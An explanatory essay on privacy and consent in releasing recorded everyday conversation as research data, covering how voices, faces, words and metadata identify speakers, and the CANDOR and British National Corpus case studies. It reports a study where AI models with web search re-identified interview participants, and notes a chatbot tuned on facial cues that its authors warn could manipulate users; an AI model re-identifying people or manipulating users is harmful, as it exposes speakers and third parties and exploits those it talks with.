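# Privacy and consent in releasing recorded everyday conversation as open research data

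## What a recorded conversation reveals and how its release is meant to be made safe

A conversational corpus is a collection of recorded conversations prepared for research, usually with transcripts and some facts about the speakers. Linguists, psychologists and engineers record phone calls, family meals, video calls and friends talking in cafés, and many share the recordings so that others can study them or train machines on them. This puts privacy at risk because a voice, a face or a remark about one's job can identify the speaker, and nobody can recall a copy once strangers have downloaded it. The people affected include the recorded speakers, meaning everyone whose voice is on the recording, whether or not they volunteered, and third parties, who took no part in the study but whom the speakers talk about or the microphone or camera picks up in passing.

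### Why researchers want the recording itself

Much of what researchers study in conversation is lost in a transcript, including differences in timing of tenths of a second, which only the original sound can settle. The pause between one person's turn and the next typically lasts about 200 milliseconds, according to the review *Human turn-taking development*, though a comparison of 24 languages by Mark Dingemanse and Andreas Liesenfeld found an average of 59 milliseconds. Speakers need at least 600 milliseconds to plan even a single word, as *The intersection of turn-taking and repair* points out, so they must start preparing an answer while the other person is still talking. Researchers disagree about how precisely speakers time their turns. In one set of corpora, about 40% of the changes of speaker involved some overlap, which led the analysts to doubt that people try to speak one at a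 time. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* replies, among other things, that listeners do not perceive a gap or overlap shorter than about 120 milliseconds.

*Building and curating conversational corpora for diversity-aware language science and technology* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2022) advises corpus builders not to discard anything in advance, including "um", laughs, sighs and audible breaths, and to keep every transcript linked to its recording, because a transcript is always a selection. Video also captures gaze, gesture and facial expression. A founding principle of conversation analysis, the close study of how people organise talk, is that researchers record an interaction as faithfully and fully as they can. *The ethics of collecting, curating, and sharing data in conversation analysis* (Antaki, Keevallik and De Stefani, 2025) observes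 that this principle causes ethical problems at every stage of a study, from recruiting people to sharing the files.

One reason to share recordings is that other researchers can then check the analysis. Harvey Sacks, whose work in the 1960s founded conversation analysis, said he used tapes partly so that others could examine the same material if "they wanted to be able to disagree with me". *Should we share qualitative data?* (Joyce, Douglass and colleagues, 2022), which quotes him, adds that reuse saves money and spares people the intrusion of another round of recording. Many languages also have very little recorded conversation to share. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse gathered corpora in 67 languages that total only 705 hours. They estimate that one hour can be enough to find the small words listeners use to signal "go on" or "what did you say?", so even a small release can be useful.

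Engineers want recorded conversation for their own reasons. Speech recognisers learn mostly from people reading aloud, which sounds little like conversation. Developers of spoken dialogue systems want each speaker on a separate track, so that overlaps and brief murmurs of agreement remain observable, as *DuplexChat* (2026) explains. Such recordings are scarce. *DialogueSidon* (2026) lists mainly telephone corpora such as Fisher, which has about 2,000 hours. *DuplexChat* got around the shortage by collecting public podcasts and separating the voices with software, which produced about 415,000 hours. With demand on that scale, engineers can easily put a corpus that linguists recorded to study pauses to secondary use, meaning any use other than the one it was collected for.

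### Four ways a recording can identify someone

A recording can identify a person through the voice, the face and surroundings, the words spoken, and the data that accompany it. Personally identifiable information (PII) is any detail that points to a particular person, alone or in combination with other details.

Acquaintances may recognise a voice at once, and software can match it to other recordings. Changing its pitch leaves speech patterns in place, according to *Anonymisation for image, audio and video data*, guidance from the UK Data Service, a social research archive. Video can also show a face, a room, a uniform or the layout of a street. *Social interaction is among people* (2023), an article from the Swiss linguistics project CHORD-talk-in-interaction, gives the hypothetical example of friends filmed playing a board game at home. A viewer who knows the room may recognise them even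 if an editor has distorted the voices and masked the picture. Audio can also reveal surroundings through background speech, room acoustics and markers of location, according to *New Challenges for Content Privacy in Speech and Audio* (Williams, Pizzi and colleagues, 2023).

The accompanying data, such as age, home region, profession or survey answers, can help identify a speaker, even though they look the most harmless. Latanya Sweeney calculated in 2000 that the combination of ZIP code, gender and date of birth is unique for about 87% of the US population. Wen and Li (2026) cite this result in *AgentDoxx* as a classic warning.

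What people say can also identify them, even if they mention no names. Suppose two friends agree to record a conversation for a language study. One says that she is tired from nursing nights at the children's hospital, that her twins started school in September, and that her brother is still fighting the insurers over the fire at his restaurant. In a city of 500,000 people, suppose 600 nurses work nights at that hospital, eight of them have twins, and only one has twins who have just started school. Her remarks about her job and her twins, neither of them secret, are enough to single her out, and a newspaper report on the fire provides a surname to check.

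*Privacy Disclosure of Similarity Rank in Speech and Language Processing* (Bäckström, Vali and colleagues, 2025) measures this kind of narrowing in bits. Each bit halves the number of candidates, and the bits from independent clues add up. Singling out one resident in 500,000 takes about 19 bits. The nurse's job gives almost 10, the twins about 6 and the school start 3. If she had said less, her voice or her age in the accompanying data could have supplied the missing bits.

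Software can now identify people from what they say in a transcript. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) describes an attack on interview transcripts openly released by Anthropic, an AI company that had interviewed 1,250 professionals about AI in their work. With a few prompts in plain language, an AI model with web search matched projects that scientists described to published papers. Wen and Li extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and obtained 43 matches (3.4%) that survived repeated checking. They had no true identities to check these matches against, so they also built 822 artificial interviews around real people whose names they knew. The strongest models named the right person in 47 to 48% of them. Masking the names of people, places and organisations helped surprisingly little. In a sample of transcripts that models had already matched to the right person, at least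 one model still succeeded on 85% after masking. The people behind the artificial interviews had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit, and an interview about work contains more professional detail than everyday conversation, so these percentages probably overstate the risk to an ordinary speaker. Masking is still likely to be weak protection for everyday conversation, because it leaves in the other details that speakers give about their lives.

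### How software compares two voices

The standard tool for recognizing a voice is the speaker embedding, often called a voiceprint, which is a list of numbers computed from speech that comes out similar for recordings of the same person. *MT2KD* (2024) and *Guided Speaker Embedding* (2024) describe a widely used system, ECAPA-TDNN, which cuts the sound into short slices and measures the energy of each slice in different frequency bands. A neural network turns these measurements into a list of numbers for each slice. A pooling step then takes a weighted average over all the slices and records how much the numbers vary, so that clips of any length produce lists of the same length. The final list has 192 numbers in *Beyond Short Segments* (2026). Engineers train the network to identify which of many known speakers produced each clip. They then remove the layer that picks the speaker and use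 the lists, which also work for people who were not in the training data.

To compare two lists a and b, the software usually computes their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| × |b|), where |a| = √(a₁² + a₂² + …)

The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and falls towards −1 as they diverge. With lists of only three numbers, (2, 1, 2) scores 8/9, or 0.89, with (2, 2, 1) and 4/9, or 0.44, with (−1, 2, 2).

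Speaker verification means deciding whether two recordings come from the same person. The system accepts a pair if its score reaches a threshold, and somebody has to choose that threshold. Suppose testers try 100 pairs of clips from the same person and 1,000 pairs from different people:

| Threshold | Same-speaker pairs missed | Different-speaker pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 of 100 (2%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
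| 0.6 | 5 of 100 (5%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |
| 0.7 | 12 of 100 (12%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |

At a threshold of 0.6, both error rates are 5%, so the system's equal error rate (EER) is 5%. A system that guesses at random has an EER of 50%.

According to Thebaud, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs*, the EER on a standard test that uses YouTube interviews with celebrities fell from 8.8% with an older statistical method to 0.8% with ECAPA-TDNN. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) report in *ReDimNet2+* that they reached 0.35% with four-second clips, and about 2% after degrading the sound with noise, filters and telephone-style compression. They caution that a low score on this test does not prove reliability in real-world conditions, but anyone can download their trained system and try it. Part of their training material derives from Common Voice, a collection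 of recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud for speech recognition, so their use of it is itself a secondary use. General-purpose AI models that accept sound are much worse at matching voices. Thebaud and colleagues measured EERs between about 22% and 48% for these models, although most of them identified the speaker's gender correctly more than 90% of the time.

Speaker identification means searching a set of known voices for the one that matches a recording. The system in *Using the enrollment gallery as evidence* (2026) scores the unknown voice against every speaker in the set, picks the highest scorer, and then verifies whether that candidate is a match. When Bäckström and colleagues searched among 1,251 celebrities, the right one ranked first in 96.7% of tries, though a larger set makes a false match more likely. To name a stranger in a corpus this way, a searcher needs another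 recording of that person with their name attached, such as a podcast or a video post.

A transcript can help identify a speaker even without the audio. In *SPARC*, Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026) had language models compare about 200 words from one podcast episode with text from another and judge whether the same person was speaking. The best models had equal error rates (EERs) between 25% and 29%, which is far from reliable but much better than guessing. Cutting the text to 50 words weakened the strongest models most. The EER is also an incomplete measure of the privacy risk. Someone searching for a real person would want a strict threshold, such as one that wrongly matches only 1% of different-speaker pairs. At that threshold, two models with nearly the same EER differed more than twofold in how many same-speaker pairs they found.

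### Consent, anonymisation and data-use agreements

As a safeguard, consent assumes that people can judge what they are agreeing to. Tufts University's *IRB Protocol Application*, a request to an ethics board, proposed to approach up to 200 students and staff who were already chatting on campus, film them, and publish the video under an open licence with faces and voices unobscured. The consent form would warn participants that researchers might use the recordings forever. Participants could refuse to have their age and profession published, watch the footage, and have any part of it destroyed. The researchers also planned to choose situations where the cameras would not catch bystanders. The consent form for *TEIDAN* (2026), a multilingual corpus of group conversation, lets each participant block redistribution of the video, or of both video and sound.

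No consent form can list every future use. Broad consent covers them by describing uses only in general terms, but some critics argue that it can never be fully informed. Joyce and colleagues report the defence that research is never fully foreseeable, since in some fields even the questions take shape after the recording. They also cite interviews in which participants in sensitive studies broadly supported sharing but voiced concern about misuse when pressed. The defence works better for new research questions than for new technologies. Someone who agreed twenty years ago to a study of pauses in her speech had little chance to consider that her voice might be searched for across the web. Sometimes the wording of the consent form is also at fault. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* criticises Anthropic's consent text for stressing the benefits of the interviews and playing down the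 risk of re-identification.

De-identification means removing or masking identifying details, for instance by giving speakers aliases, covering a spoken surname with noise or blurring a face, but the person may still be recognisable. Anonymisation is stricter. It requires that nobody can identify the person by means that people are reasonably likely to use, which is also the test in European data protection law. Researchers often write "anonymised" when they have only de-identified, and at the Swiss workshop behind the article from CHORD-talk-in-interaction, the linguist Lorenza Mondada said that "anonymisation is a myth". Editing out details relies on the editor foreseeing what each one will mean to somebody else, and few editors would think to delete the mention of the nurse's twins. Such editing also harms the research. Blurring a face removes gaze and expression, and the UK Data Service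 warns that altering voices is expensive for large collections and can greatly reduce their value.

A data-use agreement is a contract in which the recipient accepts limits on the use of the data, such as a ban on identifying speakers. It works only if recipients keep their word or somebody notices when they do not. The *Ground Rules* of TalkBank, a large archive of spoken language, forbid users to build the data into commercial products or large language models, or to put recordings on the web without the contributor's permission. Users may upload data to an AI service only if they have turned off the service's storage of that data.

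Rules of this kind work better when the archive knows who its users are. Open download lets anyone take a copy, while controlled access limits release to approved applicants. TalkBank's *Data Access Levels* sets several levels between these. The archive's child-language recordings require only a confirmed email address. Clinical collections require a verified academic post and a written promise to follow the rules, and the most sensitive ones also require an interview and proof of ethics training.

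Archives can compensate for a weaker safeguard by strengthening another. KIParla, a corpus of spoken Italian that the Swiss workshop discussed, offers its de-identified transcripts to everyone. Only registered users with an academic affiliation can access the audio, in which noise covers names but voices are unchanged. If a speaker withdraws consent, the team takes down the audio and leaves the transcript online. This doesn't remove copies that users have already saved, and the team can ask for their deletion only if it knows who has them.

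### Who can be harmed

Recorded speakers face the most direct risk. An employer or a former partner might find them and learn something they said in confidence, or a fraudster might imitate their voice. The nurse in the café signed a consent form, but her brother did not, and she could not consent for him. If she adds that he lied to the insurers about the wiring, the recording exposes him too. Most ordinary conversation mentions third parties like him.

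Releasing a corpus can also harm strangers who aren't in the data, because systems trained on it are used on other people. *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (Papakyriakopoulos, Bourke and colleagues, 2023) describes software that screens job applicants by their speech, which may put speakers of non-standard varieties at a disadvantage, and systems that monitor prisoners' phone calls and probably transcribe Black speakers less accurately. Narrow training data is often the cause, so protecting these strangers can mean recording more kinds of people, which increases the risk to the people recorded. Bäckström and colleagues point out that if two people have similar voices, something discovered about one is more likely to be true of the other, who may never have been recorded. Nobody asks any of these strangers for consent, and deleting the speakers' names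 doesn't protect them. Any protection they have comes from limits on use, such as TalkBank's ban on putting its data into language models.

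## The CANDOR corpus: video calls between strangers, with consent to public release

The CANDOR corpus contains 1,656 video calls between strangers that the American coaching company BetterUp recorded in 2020 and later released to researchers. Participants agreed beforehand that their recordings might become public, and the consent form warned them that someone might identify them. Their consent should therefore justify the release, if advance consent can justify releasing a conversation at all.

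CANDOR stands for "Conversation: A Naturalistic Dataset of Online Recordings". An unrelated corpus of the same name (Muller and Ortiz Barrañón, 2026) brings together existing recordings of dysarthric speech, which is speech that a motor disorder has made hard to understand.

### Recruitment and the consent form

Reece, Cooney and colleagues (2023) recruited speakers for the CANDOR corpus through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and accepted adults living in the United States. About 15,000 people filled in the first survey. A program paired them by the hours they had free, without regard to age, race or any other personal characteristic. Many calls never happened, and more than 3,000 people reported at least one partner who failed to turn up.

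The researchers set no topic. They told participants to talk for at least 25 minutes and to "just imagine you have met someone at a social event". The average call lasted 31 minutes, and the corpus holds more than 850 hours of talk by 1,456 people aged 19 to 66. Participants talked about the pandemic, the presidential election and police killings, and they talked about their families throughout the year.

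Before joining, each person read a consent form that made six points:

1. They would talk with another person for at least 25 minutes.
2. The researchers would record sound and video.
3. They would complete surveys before and after the conversation.
4. They would receive $0.85 for the first survey and another $14.15 for completing the call and the final survey, so $15 in all.
5. The researchers would share their data, including the recordings, with other researchers and might make it publicly available.
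6. Taking part carried a risk of personal identification because of the recordings.

The team then asked for a second confirmation, and only people who gave both could continue. Reece and colleagues say they added this step partly because releasing identifiable recordings is sensitive. As they describe it, though, the second question was whether people were comfortable having a recorded conversation with a stranger, not whether they were comfortable with its release. People answered both questions before they were matched with a partner. An outside ethics board approved the study.

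### What the reviewers removed and what they kept

The team recorded about 2,000 completed calls, watched them, and flagged about 300 for removal. Some had technical faults. In others, someone who had not consented appeared on camera, for example because a participant wanted the other caller to say hello to one of their children. The account of the review does not break down the total by reason.

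This rule protects third parties who are seen but not those who are only talked about. There must be many of the latter, since participants constantly discuss their families. A stricter rule would probably have left very little to release. Recording started as soon as the first person joined, so some files contain people talking to themselves while they waited. Reece and colleagues advise researchers to exclude this waiting time from their statistics.

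One member of the team spent a year watching all 850 hours and taking notes, which point other researchers to calls that were unusually warm or awkward. Some of the notes also give a speaker's approximate age, home region and family situation alongside something sensitive about their health or upbringing, and the published article quotes examples. These notes don't name the speakers, but an old friend might still recognize one from the details.

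The notes are also easier to access than the videos. Researchers have to register for the recordings, but the spreadsheet of notes is in a separate online repository with the analysis code, and the article mentions no registration for that repository.

### Surveys, personality scores and linked calls

Researchers who obtain the corpus can download each speaker's raw video and sound, a synchronised version of each call, or the survey data alone. The release also includes transcripts and computed measures of voice, wording and facial expression. In the surveys, participants reported their mood, personality and feelings about the conversation. They also rated their partner's intelligence, social status and personality, so the data on a speaker can include a stranger's opinions of them.

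The corpus also includes participants' age, gender, race, education and political views, and some of the groups are small. *Advancing an Interdisciplinary Science of Conversation* (Reece, Cooney and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, lists 83 participants aged 55 or older and 32 with a doctorate. If age and education were unrelated, only about two people would belong to both groups. Anyone who knew that an older acquaintance with a doctorate had taken part would have very few videos to check.

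Researchers can collect less personal data. *ConfLab* (2022), a dataset of people mingling at a scientific conference, has no survey answers on gender, ethnicity or country of origin because a chair of the conference spoke up for the attendees while the researchers were designing the survey. Its documentation still acknowledges that acquaintances could recognise people in the videos, and that conference photographs could help others do so. Leaving these questions out also limits what researchers can study. Reece and colleagues needed data on race to find that white participants gave 15% fewer brief signals of listening, such as "mhm", to Black partners than to white ones.

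The corpus also shows which calls belong to the same speaker. The TalkBank archive's copy, described in *CABank English CANDOR Corpus*, includes a file listing every conversation each speaker took part in. Researchers want this information to see whether people behave differently with different partners. *Personality Differences Drive Conversational Dynamics* (2024) notes that speakers who made more than one call had a new partner each time.

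The published paper gives two different counts of these repeat speakers. In its description of the participants, more than half had more than two conversations and 33% had more than three, but in its discussion the same shares had two or more and three or more. The counts in the discussion are correct. The 2022 version of the paper has "2+" and "3+", which somebody apparently misread as "more than two" and "more than three" while editing. The counts in the description are also impossible. The 1,656 calls had two speakers each, so there were 3,312 places to fill. If half of the 1,456 participants had made at least three calls, including 33% who had made at least four, and everyone else had made one, they would have filled about 3,390.

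Linked calls make a speaker easier to identify because clues from separate conversations add up. For example, a woman might take part in three calls. Of the roughly 250 million adults in the United States, about 2 million share her gender and exact age. In the first call she names her home state, which has 2% of the population, narrowing the 2 million to about 40,000. In the second she mentions a job that one adult in 2,000 does, which alone would narrow the 2 million to about 1,000. In the third she describes growing up on a farm, as one in 20 did, which alone would leave about 100,000. If the clues are independent, all three calls together leave one candidate.

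Linking a speaker's calls also makes recognition more damaging. A colleague who recognizes a woman in a call about her job can find her other two calls, in which she may have talked about her marriage. Removing the speaker identifiers would have had a limited effect, since speaker verification software could probably restore most of the links from the voices. It would have had more effect on researchers who download only the surveys, because they would have no voices to match.

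### Who may use the recordings

BetterUp told participants that the recordings might become publicly available, but it chose a more restricted release. Researchers apply through a request form and accept four terms of use, which Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, reproduce in an appendix:

- They may use the data only for academic or scientific research and never commercially.
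- They may not republish the dataset, changed or unchanged, without BetterUp's permission.
- They may not use it to identify or locate the people in the recordings, or to gather information about them beyond what the dataset provides.
- If speakers reveal personally identifiable information about themselves, researchers agree "not to use, analyze, share, or publish that information in any form".

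The terms forbid identifying speakers. The last term is hard to apply. If it covers only information such as names and addresses, it leaves out details about work and family that can single somebody out. If it covers those details too, researchers can hardly study what people in the corpus talk about. Either way, it applies only to what speakers reveal about themselves. The ban on identification also covers only people who appear in the recordings, so neither term protects a brother or an ex-husband whom a speaker describes.

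To get the TalkBank copy, applicants must first get BetterUp's approval, then register with TalkBank and request access by email. They must also accept TalkBank's rules, including the ban on putting its data into large language models. BetterUp's four terms contain no such ban, and researchers who download the corpus directly from BetterUp don't have to accept TalkBank's rules, so they can use the same calls to train a language model for non-commercial research.

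According to BetterUp's page *The CANDOR Corpus*, more than 250 universities and researchers were using the data when the company wrote the page. The application form gives BetterUp a record of who they are, but it doesn't show what they do with the recorded faces and voices on their own computers.

### What people have done with it

Much of the later research is the kind a participant might have expected. *Acoustic and Facial Markers of Perceived Conversational Success in Spontaneous Speech* (2026) examines how voices and faces relate to the ratings that people gave their conversations. Other studies sort the speakers in ways they may not have expected. Some participants had answered questionnaires on social skill and communication that psychologists use to measure autistic traits. *Articulatory Entrainment and Coordination Complexity in Spontaneous Autistic and Non-autistic Dialogue* (2026)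 used these answers, which people had given for a study of conversation, to class anyone who scored 6 or more on either scale as having elevated autistic traits. It excluded their conversations from the comparison, and noted that they had no diagnosis.

Engineers have used the calls, recorded in 2020, to build and test conversational AI. Lee and colleagues wanted a chatbot that people would enjoy talking to. After each call, participants had rated how positive or negative they had felt. The researchers trained a model to divide this rating among the individual remarks in the conversation, using software that read facial expressions to help credit remarks after which the listener seemed pleased. They then used the model's scores to train Meta's language model Llama 2 to make remarks that would earn credit. Crowd workers judged the trained version's replies likely to make a user feel good in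 44% of cases, compared with 27% for the original.

Lee and colleagues warn that chatbots which read subtle facial cues could manipulate people. They state that they followed BetterUp's terms and used nothing that explicitly and uniquely identifies anyone, but their paper prints dialogue in which a speaker mentions their own medical care. The speaker is not named, so printing the dialogue may well comply with the terms, but anyone can now read it without agreeing to them.

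Developers of voice assistants also use the corpus. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) lists it among the main public corpora for training systems that can listen and speak at the same time. *DuplexCascade* (2026) reports tests of how such systems handle the pauses and changes of speaker in CANDOR recordings.

Of the corpus's uses, *Investigating Identity Signals in Conversational Facial Dynamics via Disentangled Expression Features* (2025) comes closest to the risk on the consent form. The researchers tested whether software can recognise people by how their faces move when they talk. They used clips of 1,429 speakers. For 751 of them, repeat calls allowed a harder test across different calls, with changes in appearance and surroundings. Matching clips to anonymous labels probably doesn't break BetterUp's ban, because nobody learns a name. However, a method that works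 on labels would work equally well on named videos, where it could identify people.

The corpus reached a wide audience outside research through *30 minutes with a stranger* (2025), an interactive article by the journalist Alvin Chang in The Pudding. The article uses drawn figures in place of the speakers and shows how their moods changed over the half-hour call. Most people felt better by the end, and their average mood rating rose from 6 to 7.4. Chang gave the speakers pseudonyms and wrote that he could not publish the videos for privacy reasons. But he also included speakers' ages and details of their work and opinions, which might be enough for someone who knows them to recognize them.

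In Storybench's interview *Exploring Human Connection*, Chang said he also left out sound and video because he thought few readers would sit through the slow parts. He said he would consider using more of both if he made the piece again. He would probably need BetterUp's permission, since its terms ban republishing. Journalism may also fall outside the terms, which allow only academic or scientific research, unless BetterUp interprets them broadly.

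None of these works reports harm to a participant. After several years of use, that is some reassurance, but it is weak because harm could go unreported. Someone traced through the recordings by a former partner might never learn how they were found, and someone embarrassed by a printed excerpt might not want to draw attention to it.

### Consent before anyone has spoken

Participants consented before they knew whom they would meet or what they would say. Choi (2025), in *The Conversational Context Problem*, argues that this is a basic flaw in how researchers collect speech. People often start with general remarks and reveal more as they become comfortable, and they may notice halfway through an answer that they have said something private. When they consent only once, beforehand, everything they say later counts as equally approved.

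CANDOR supports her argument, because even its makers misjudged what people would say. Strangers usually disclose less than close friends do, so Reece and colleagues warned that the corpus might be poorly suited to studying self-disclosure. But their reviewer found deep disclosures in an unexpected number of conversations. Chang was also surprised by how many calls touched on things people might not tell their friends or family. If the researchers who designed the study didn't expect this, participants on their first call could hardly have expected it.

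Choi also objects that a recorded answer contains traces of whoever asked the question, who has often not consented. This objection carries less weight for CANDOR, because both people on each call consented.

The form was also vague about what would happen afterwards. It named identification as a risk, but not how it might happen or what might follow. The only uses it mentioned were sharing with researchers and public release. This is broad consent, and it has the weakness its critics describe. In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, few participants would have imagined that their expressions might train a chatbot. But some of the later uses were foreseeable. When the article appeared, it presented the corpus as material for training machine learning models and mentioned emotion detection in conversational AI. The form could have mentioned machine training in 2020 too, since engineers had been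 training speech software on recorded calls for decades.

The consent can be defended on the grounds that the participants were adults, that BetterUp told them plainly about the public release, and that the researchers asked them twice. The release was one of only six points put to them, and the risk of identification was another. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues point out in their guidance on speech datasets that speakers who know their words may become public are less likely to say something they would not want released. More than half of the participants also came back for at least one more call, when they already knew what half an hour with a stranger was like. It would be rather patronising to insist that they couldn't really consent. Some people are happy to talk openly about hard times, and may even want others to hear about them.

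This reply is convincing about the recording and about letting researchers watch it, but less convincing about what came later. People who returned for a second call had experienced being recorded but not having the recording made public, because the release came after the last calls in November 2020. The second confirmation, as described, did not repeat the question about release. People may also lose sight of a warning they read before the call while they spend half an hour talking to a friendly listener.

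The reply also gives no reason for not asking for consent again after the call. In the procedure Reece and colleagues describe, participants went straight from the call to a survey about their partner and their own feelings, and then to payment, without being asked again. The survey could have included a question about whether, now that they knew what they had said, they still agreed to the recording's release. Because most of the $15 depended on finishing, the researchers would also have had to promise the same payment to people who said no.

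### Letting people choose how much to share

A form with several levels of release would give speakers more than a yes or a no. The University of California San Diego's Impact Lab, which records conversations along with physiological measurements, uses one with five options. UCSD Impact Lab's *Data Release Survey* tells participants that their sound and video will be identifiable and asks them to tick one box:

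| Participant's choice | What the lab keeps | What other people may receive |
|---|---|---|
| Full use and sharing | Original sound and video | Original sound and video |
| Use the original, share only a de-identified version | Original sound and video | De-identified data |
| Use and share only a de-identified version | De-identified data | De-identified data |
| Use a de-identified version, share nothing | De-identified data | Nothing |
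| Delete everything | No sound or video | Nothing |

The de-identified data include voice frequency values and stick figures that show how a person moved. The form also specifies some uses that are not covered by CANDOR's six points, such as playing a clip to future participants or showing it in a talk. The TEIDAN corpus applies a simpler version of the same idea by letting speakers block redistribution.

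The form is too confident in promising that nobody will be able to identify a person from the de-identified data. Frequency values can retain some of what makes a voice recognisable, and researchers are already testing whether people can be identified from movement alone, as in the facial study of CANDOR. It would be more accurate to say that de-identification makes identifying people much harder.

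The two speakers in a call may also make different choices, one for full sharing and the other for deletion. CANDOR has a separate file for each speaker, so a team could release only one side, but a reply such as "I'm so sorry, how long were you in hospital?" would still reveal what the other person said. The safe rule is to let the more cautious speaker decide for the whole call, which means that either person can remove the other's contribution from research.

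If speakers could choose which calls to release, they would probably withhold those in which they had revealed most, which may be the ones that researchers on trust or loneliness need. CANDOR is already skewed towards people willing to talk to strangers online, and these withdrawals would also skew it towards small talk. That would be a real loss, but researchers who accept the principle of consent have to accept that some people will refuse.

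Choi proposes going further with what she calls "streaming consent". Speakers could change their decision during a conversation and later have segments excluded because of what they had revealed. Having a button for this during the call would make an ordinary chat rather strange, and people may not notice a problem until the conversation has moved on. Reviewing the recording afterwards seems more practical, and the planned campus recordings at Tufts University would have let participants do that.

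Having speakers review their recordings would have added a moderate cost to CANDOR. Paying them another $14.15 per call to watch it and mark passages for removal would have come to about $47,000 for the 3,312 speaker places, plus the cost of an editor to cut those passages and look for later remarks that referred to them. This review lets people judge their own words, which they cannot do when they sign a form in advance, but it does not help them predict what software will do with a recording ten years later.

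### What a promise of withdrawal is worth

A participant who regrets the release years later can only try to withdraw the recording, and the six points that Reece and colleagues list from the consent form don't mention withdrawal after release. Other archives have at least settled who is responsible for handling such requests. Databrary, a library of research videos, requires in its *Terms and Conditions of Use* that people use recordings only as the research subjects permitted. Because it typically keeps no information that connects a person's identity to particular files, it leaves the original researcher or their institution to respond to participants' deletion requests.

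This arrangement protects privacy because the archive has no list of names to leak, but withdrawal then depends on someone else having kept a list. If a researcher destroys the key that links names to files, participants are safer from a data breach, but the researcher may no longer be able to find their recordings. Participants could avoid this problem by keeping a random code that matches their file, as long as they don't lose it over the years.

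After finding the file, BetterUp could remove the call from its own site, ask TalkBank to do the same and write to everyone who had obtained the corpus. The partner's half of the conversation would either disappear too or remain, with all its references to the person who left. The reviewer's notes would need editing. Excerpts in published papers would remain, and a chatbot already trained on the call would be unlikely to change. A consent form can honestly promise only that a team will stop distributing a recording and ask known recipients to delete their copies.

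## The British National Corpus: everyday talk and the people who did not volunteer

CANDOR's participants consented before they knew what they would say, whereas most of the people whose conversations are in the British National Corpus (BNC) learned only after they had talked that they had been taped. The BNC, released in 1994, holds about 100 million words of British English, mostly writing. About 4.2 million words are everyday conversation that volunteers taped as they went about their lives. The volunteers had agreed beforehand, but most of their families, friends and colleagues had not, and the absent people they talked about had no say.

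### 124 volunteers and almost 1,300 other speakers

According to the *BNC User Reference Guide*, interviewers for the British National Corpus recruited 124 people aged 15 or over from across the United Kingdom, balancing them as far as possible by sex, age and social class. Each volunteer carried a portable tape recorder for two to seven days, tried to record every conversation, and logged when and where each one took place and who else was there. Love (2017), in *The Spoken British National Corpus 2014*, puts the number of speakers at 1,408, including the volunteers, so fewer than one speaker in ten had volunteered. ICAME's *Users' Manual* describes a related project that gave recorders to London school students to tape conversations with friends.

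The volunteers had to give informed consent, which meant understanding that anything they said while the recorder was running might end up in a widely available corpus (McEnery and Hardie, 2012, *Ethics and respondents*). The compilers wanted natural speech, so the other speakers usually had no such warning, and in many cases only the person carrying the recorder knew about it. Volunteers were supposed to tell everyone afterwards that they had been recorded, and explain why. Anyone who was unhappy could have the recording erased.

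Other linguists had also recorded people without telling them first. The Survey of English Usage's *The London-Lund Corpus of Spoken English* lists "surreptitiously recorded conversations" among its contents. According to ICAME's *Data Collection*, researchers recorded a few telephone calls and some face-to-face conversations for a New Zealand corpus this way, then told the speakers immediately afterwards and let them veto the use of the tape.

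Asking permission after recording has one advantage over CANDOR's procedure, in that people know what they have said when they decide. The BNC's veto was also strong, since one person could have a whole conversation removed. But the person asking was a friend, a spouse or perhaps a boss, who had already made the recording and presumably hoped to keep it, so some people who minded probably did not object.

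The researchers also had little way of checking that the volunteers had asked for consent from the people they recorded. McEnery and Hardie argue that researchers cannot ethically use a recording if they have any doubt that the volunteer followed the consent procedure. That standard was hard to meet because the project relied on volunteers to describe the other speakers. Love found that speakers of unknown gender produced about 12% of the words in the conversations. Transcribers may have been unable to tell who was talking, so this doesn't prove that volunteers skipped the consent procedure. But if the researchers didn't know a speaker's gender, they could not confirm that the speaker had agreed.

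Secrecy may not have been necessary. When everyone knew about the recorder, for example at a family gathering, people were sometimes uneasy at first, but the compilers found that this "vanished quickly". If they were right, they would often have lost only the opening minutes of a conversation by asking first.

The recording agreement also described a narrower set of uses than the project was planning for. Under the agreement, the tapes would be "completely anonymous", and dictionary writers, authors of educational material and language researchers would use them. But a planning document from April 1991 already listed artificial intelligence and speech processing among the corpus's likely applications. Speech engineers are arguably language researchers, but few people who had just heard about a dictionary project would have expected them to use the tapes.

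### Silencing names on the tapes

The compilers removed full names and addresses from the transcripts and the volunteers' logs, marking the cuts in the transcripts. As worded, this rule did not cover a first name on its own. Atwell (2014), who was considering using the BNC to train software that anonymises medical records, asked on a linguists' mailing list whether anyone had tested the corpus's anonymisation. Geoffrey Sampson (2014), a linguist who had compiled a corpus of his own, replied in *Anonymity in BNC* that it was "so inadequate that it's really a joke". He said that some people's identities were easy to discover and that others were stated outright in the text.

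For years, most researchers had only the transcripts, although they could listen to the tapes at the British Library and small parts of the collection had come out on cassette and CD-ROM. The library digitised the surviving tapes in 2009 and 2010, and Oxford University's phonetics laboratory then put most of the recordings online (Coleman, Baghai-Ravary and colleagues, 2012, *Audio BNC*).

Before the release, Coleman and colleagues had to find the names in the recordings. They used a forced aligner, a program that takes a transcript and a recording and works out when each word, vowel and consonant begins and ends. For example, if a speaker said, "I saw Margaret Hollis in the chip shop," and the transcript had a marker in place of the name, the aligner could locate the end of "saw" and the beginning of "in", and the team could mute the sound between them. They checked more than 18,710 markers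 individually.

This check could confirm that the right stretch of tape was silent, but it could not find names that the original editors had missed. The method also needs a transcript, and the team had quite a few recordings that it had not yet matched to one. After muting, listeners could still hear voices, accents, laughter, background noise and whatever else people had said about their lives.

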